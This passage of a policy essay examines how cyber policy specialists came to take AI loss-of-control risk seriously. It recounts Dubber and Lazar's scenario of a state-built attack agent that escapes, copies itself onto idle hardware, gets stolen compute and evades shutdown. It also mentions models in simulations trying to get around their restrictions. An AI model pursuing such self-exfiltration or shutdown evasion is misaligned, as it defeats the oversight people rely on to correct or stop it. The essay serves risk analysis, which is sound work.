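Dubber and Lazar give some of the most direct evidence for the charge. They point out that *Cyber Persistence Theory*, the main book on persistent engagement, treats AI as a natural development within the existing contest between states rather than a disruption. They find the same tendency in other cybersecurity writing, which describes AI as helping attackers and defenders do more of what they already do.

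They are just as critical of AI safety researchers, who they think have relied on vague stories about superintelligence. Their own account starts with a government that builds an agent to attack power, fuel and water supplies. A small state might want one as a "dead hand" that would retaliate even if an enemy had killed the state's leaders. Fear of falling behind could lead governments to deploy such agents before testing them fully. If one escaped and spread, defenders would have to find every copy.

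The obvious objection is that a capable AI model is much larger than a worm. WannaCry took up a few hundred kilobytes and could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a large model needs a lot of memory and usually specialized chips. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-funded companies unnoticed, and that an agent could limit full copies to idle hardware. Their answer is stronger on detection than on performance. They concede that an agent spread over distant machines would run slowly, but they expect engineers to reduce the problem within a few years.

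An escaped agent would also need money or stolen computing power, a way for its copies to communicate, and a way to evade anyone trying to shut it down. The first such agents would probably fail at one of these. It may be hard to predict when a later one would succeed, because developers would normally test how well an agent attacks a target, not how long it can survive without them.

This scenario differs from misalignment because the escaped agent may still be pursuing the objective its government gave it, but against the wrong target or long after the war has ended. It is closer to a Morris worm that can plan. Writers who come to loss of control from military hacking tend to start with a weapon, so their accounts begin with a hostile government even if nobody is in charge by the end. Mythos 5 was also doing offensive work when it escaped, but in Anthropic's simulations several models tried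 to get around their restrictions during ordinary software engineering.

### Whether the concepts hid the problem

Cyber policy specialists seem to have noticed the danger of AI systems with their own goals late, rather than missed it entirely. The Institute for Security and Technology announced its survey nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, but philosophers and AI researchers had been writing about the danger for much longer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would escape any attempt to contain it, came out in 2014, when the Hewlett Foundation was just starting its Cyber Initiative.

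Some of that delay was reasonable, because AI systems with goals of their own had little practical importance at the time. In 2018, specialists had power grids and elections to protect, and no AI system could have broken out of a well-defended network. According to CNAS, even in 2025 models could not copy themselves out of reasonably secure systems.

Outside money and researchers also helped end the delay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, supported the survey, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported the CNAS paper. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, provided three of the four researchers who applied the idea of insider threat to misaligned models. Cyber and national security institutions might have reached the subject without this help, but probably later. Their concepts didn't stop them from understanding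 it once they had funding to study it.

A cyber policy concept that doesn't fit AI systems is a bigger problem for institutions than for analysts. An analyst who notices the poor fit can use another concept, but an official usually has to follow the definition in the rules. For example, an insider threat office whose rules define an insider as a person may have no authority to open a case on an AI agent, even if everyone there sees the need.
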